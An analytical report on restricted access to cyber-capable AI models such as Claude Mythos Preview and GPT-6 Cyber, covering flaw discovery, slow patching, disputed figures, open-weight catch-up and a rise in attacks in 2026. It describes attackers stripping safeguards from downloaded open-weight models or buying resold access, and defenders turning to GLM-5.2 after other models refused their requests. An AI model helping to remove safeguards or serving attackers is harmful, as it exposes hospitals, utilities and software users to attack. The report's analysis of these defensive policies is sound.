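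### Choosing the level of access and the defenders

Ee and his colleagues proposed three levels of access. The more harm a model could do, the fewer people should be able to use it directly.

| Level | Who can use the model | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Attackers would gain little, or have similar models already |
| Manage access | Vetted users, with more freedom for the most trusted | The model could help both sides a good deal |
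| Deny by default | A few closely supervised defenders | The model would give a criminal gang the abilities of a state |

The developer should choose controls based on the model's strongest skill. A model that matches a state's hackers at one task needs the tighter controls, even if it is mediocre at most others. Under the strictest controls, the developer can still run the model on other organisations' systems and give them the results.

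To choose defenders, the developer considers how many people depend on an organisation and how well it could use and protect the model. Makers of operating systems and cloud services rank high on both, so they get access first. A water company may be just as important but employ nobody who can run the model, so it needs money and staff along with access. Independent researchers get access later, although the flaws they find may be in software that millions of people use. Everyone with early access needs good security, because thieves may target them to steal the model.

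Too much caution is also dangerous. If a hostile state steals the model or builds its own while most defenders are still waiting for access, those defenders will face attacks they have had no chance to prepare for.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this strategy on a large scale in April 2026. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. More than 40 others that build or maintain such software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

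The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Outsiders can't check most of these figures, because the partners have published few details.

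The public record is better for open-source software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and hired six security firms to check what its models found. It reports confirmed flaws to each project's maintainers, and sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them. On 23 May the Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith posted the first totals to a security mailing list. His post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), explained that "disclosed" meant reported to maintainers, since most of the flaws were still secret. Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

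| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009. Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 650 a month and the number of patched ones by about 100.

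### Mozilla's 423 repairs

Mozilla reports in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of them, and Mozilla fixed all 271 in a single release. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 with a mixture of AI models and older methods.

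Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Few on their own would have let an attacker take over the browser, because an attacker usually has to break through more than one of Firefox's layers of defence.

Mozilla had prepared before it received Mythos Preview. Working with Anthropic, it had used an earlier model to find 22 flaws, which it fixed in a previous release. It then connected AI models to its existing testing system. A model had to write a test that triggered each suspected bug, which weeded out most false reports, and the system removed duplicates before engineers saw the rest. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla only had to swap it in. More than 100 people contributed code.

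Mozilla argued in *The zero-days are numbered* that its browser has a finite number of defects and that defenders can now find them all. It hadn't found them all by April, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more. Programmers also keep adding code, and with it new flaws. Mozilla had more lasting success with a change of design. Its logs showed the models repeatedly trying to escape from the browser's protected area by a method that had worked before, and failing because Mozilla had since blocked the whole class of attack.

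### Why finding outran fixing

An AI model can search a thousand projects at once, but people still have to confirm each flaw, make sure nobody has already fixed it, and write and test a patch. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already sorting through a flood of poor AI-written bug reports.

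A company that repairs its own code avoids much of this delay. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model than Mythos Preview. People who find flaws in other people's software have to wait for repairs, whether or not they work for an AI company. In November the security firm Alt Security said that developers had fixed five flaws it had publicly identified in software that connects AI assistants to other systems. According to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), many of the dozens of flaws the firm had reported privately were still unfixed.

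Anthropic's own checking was another bottleneck. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by early October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000 of them. It then began letting maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once.

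This got more reports out, but maintainers had to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had examined 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Other maintainers received the same flaw more than once. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many of the reported findings were duplicates of its other findings, and it stopped counting them in November.

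### The dispute over the evidence

The security specialist Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the project from early on. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called it "a fantastic PR move", noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

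He was partly right about the comparison. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as among the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen. Mythos Preview was therefore a real advance on earlier models, but it had a rival almost immediately.

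Publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each report in a public ledger. When it reveals the report, anyone can confirm that the report hasn't changed. The fingerprint can't show whether the flaw is real or serious.

Patrick Garrity, the researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who has followed the ledger most closely, reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had marked only 217 of its 37,966 findings as fixed. That comparison is too harsh, because most of the findings had never reached a maintainer, and Anthropic reported 629 patches on its main page. Garrity also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger.

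Still, he was right that the company's figures don't agree. Anthropic normally reveals a flaw about 45 days after the patch, so the ledger could leave out recent patches. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 patches on the main page in early September. All of those should have appeared in the ledger by November, but it showed 217 then, so the delay can't explain the gap.

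Garrity also worried that other people were finding flaws that Anthropic had yet to report, because the number of findings marked as duplicates had risen from two to 1,670 in two months. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that it recorded twice itself, so the rise mostly reflects poor sorting. Better evidence for his worry is that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, and in one case described by VulnCheck, the company AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic's report arrived.

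Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. Maintainers can't rely on that figure to know what to expect, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out without the firms' review. The figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. The models also overrated the danger. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

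Only two of the 442 flaws that Garrity traced are known to have been used in attacks, and he doubts that the rest were much use to attackers. He may be right, but the project was meant to repair flaws before anyone used them, so the number would also be low if the project had succeeded.

### OpenAI's broader programme

*Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders* describes how OpenAI expanded its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of defenders who had passed identity checks. They could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refuses fewer security requests and can, for example, analyse compiled programs. OpenAI preferred objective checks to choosing favoured organisations. LRQA's *UK Cyber FY26 The Defenders Window Threat Intelligence Report* contrasts the programme with Glasswing, which was then open to only about 50 firms.

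A broad programme reaches small security firms and independent researchers, but each extra user gives impostors and thieves another chance to get access, as with shared research files. A broad programme is reasonable as long as the developer keeps the model on its own computers and monitors its use, because a developer such as OpenAI can close a stolen account but nobody can recall a stolen copy of the model.

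The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June and merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access in October (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). OpenAI first released its stronger GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers in November (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

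### How long the head start lasts

Attackers can wait for an open-weight model that is good enough, then download it and remove its safeguards. AISI estimated this wait by giving open and closed models the same tests and comparing the release dates of models with similar results. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the wait had been six to ten months.

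In October Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3. This doesn't mean the gap had grown since AISI's July estimate, because the two organisations used different tests and models.

Neither estimate directly predicts how long it takes to match a sudden advance such as Mythos Preview. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test on compiled programs. Four to seven months after Glasswing's launch is between early August and early November. Defenders should therefore assume most of this head start is gone.

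Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

#### What open-weight developers can do

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai also gave defenders a small head start, delaying publication of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and letting selected security partners use the model in the meantime. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after publication. Two weeks is about the average time needed to patch one serious flaw, so the delay could help with a few urgent repairs but not with a backlog of thousands of flaws.

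Moonshot, another Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so attackers still gained far more from the new model than Moonshot took away. This method has the advantage of not ending on a fixed date. Somebody could train the missing material back in, but that would probably take more effort than removing the model's refusals.

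#### A worked example

Suppose defenders know of 5,000 flaws, repair r of them a month, and have L months before attackers can download a comparable model. They will have 5,000 − rL flaws left to repair when the head start ends.

| Repairs per month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,600 | 4,300 |
| 400 | 3,400 | 2,200 |
| 800 | 1,800 | 0 |

The first row is closest to what has happened with Anthropic's open-source reports. At that pace, extending the head start by three months would give defenders time to fix only 300 more flaws, and a delay like Z.ai's would give them time to fix about 50 more. Quadrupling the rate of repairs would fix 1,200 more in the first four months. Mozilla's record suggests that an increase that large is possible where a project has paid engineers and a system for sorting reports.

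The order of repairs matters too. If 500 of the flaws are serious and maintainers fix those first, at 100 repairs a month they will finish them in five months. Users then have to install the patches, and attackers can quickly turn a patch into an exploit, so repairs made in the last few weeks may come too late for many users.

The example also assumes that nobody finds any more flaws. If 650 new reports arrived each month and maintainers fixed 100, a backlog of 5,000 would grow to 8,300 in six months. Some reports are false or trivial, so the real situation is less serious, but finding more flaws won't improve it.

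### Who gets left out

Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about hospitals, utilities and ports, which have old equipment and few security staff. Until now, many have been safe partly because human attackers were scarce. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American companies. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* says that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved in both companies' programmes.

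R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* argues that restricting access doesn't stop attackers from getting capable models and only shuts out defenders who weren't selected. The security team at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had this problem while investigating a break-in. The safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios.

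That is a strong argument against crude safeguards, but a weaker one for giving everyone the best model at once. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If both had received Mythos Preview in April, the gang would probably have put it to use first.

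A hospital also doesn't need the model if the companies that make its software have it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the project's 150 new members came from more than 15 countries and included organisations in power, water and healthcare. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Choosing members by how many people an attack could affect sensibly favours suppliers over their customers, but it would exclude a small company whose one product controls a few hundred water plants.

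In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, to run Claude Security's scans, and said it was working with other companies to build the model into their security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users of these products receive only a result, such as a suggested patch or an alert, and can't ask the model to write an attack. This could bring the model to many more defenders at much less risk.

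Even with early access to a model, defenders still need people to install patches and answer alerts. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion for essential services, covering training, technical support and subsidised access. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for engineers to work inside such organisations, and for tools tested on copies of those organisations' systems. Their plan is expensive, but it addresses the staff shortage that has held back repairs so far.

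### Whether the announcement alerted attackers

Anthropic could hardly have kept the project secret. Fortune had already reported in March that the company was testing a model with advanced abilities and security risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026). With 50 organisations involved, word would probably have leaked soon anyway.

Attackers learned that an AI model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This was a vague hint, since it didn't reveal where the flaws were, and attackers could already see that AI models were getting better at finding them. Anthropic hides the name of each affected project until the disclosure period ends. A greater danger is that the announcement named organisations with access to the model, so thieves know which ones to target.

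The publicity also prompted defenders without access to the model to act. Anthropic says many organisations began scanning their own code with publicly available models, and Ee and Kraprayoon report that the US Treasury urged major banks to test their systems. Microsoft's group could repair DNA screening quietly because a few companies controlled the filters. But millions of organisations have to update their software, and nobody can warn them all in private, so Anthropic was right to announce the project.

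### The attacks of autumn 2026

Six months after Glasswing began, attacks were increasing. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen almost eightfold. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

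The head start evidently did not prevent a surge in attacks. The British agency said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Restricting the strongest models does not stop attackers from using open ones, and the resold accounts show that some providers' checks on their customers are failing.

But the surge doesn't show that Glasswing's repairs were useless. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Finding new flaws in Linux wouldn't protect a company that was broken into because it never installed last year's updates. The Japanese figures are also hard to interpret, because people only suspect that AI was involved in many of the breaches.

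Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the project, so an autumn with few attacks wouldn't have proved that it worked either. Investigators could learn more by listing the flaws that attackers used and asking AI companies which ones their models had already found. If many were still waiting to be fixed, the companies should put more money into repairs. If hardly any were, the models have been searching the wrong software, or attackers don't need new flaws.
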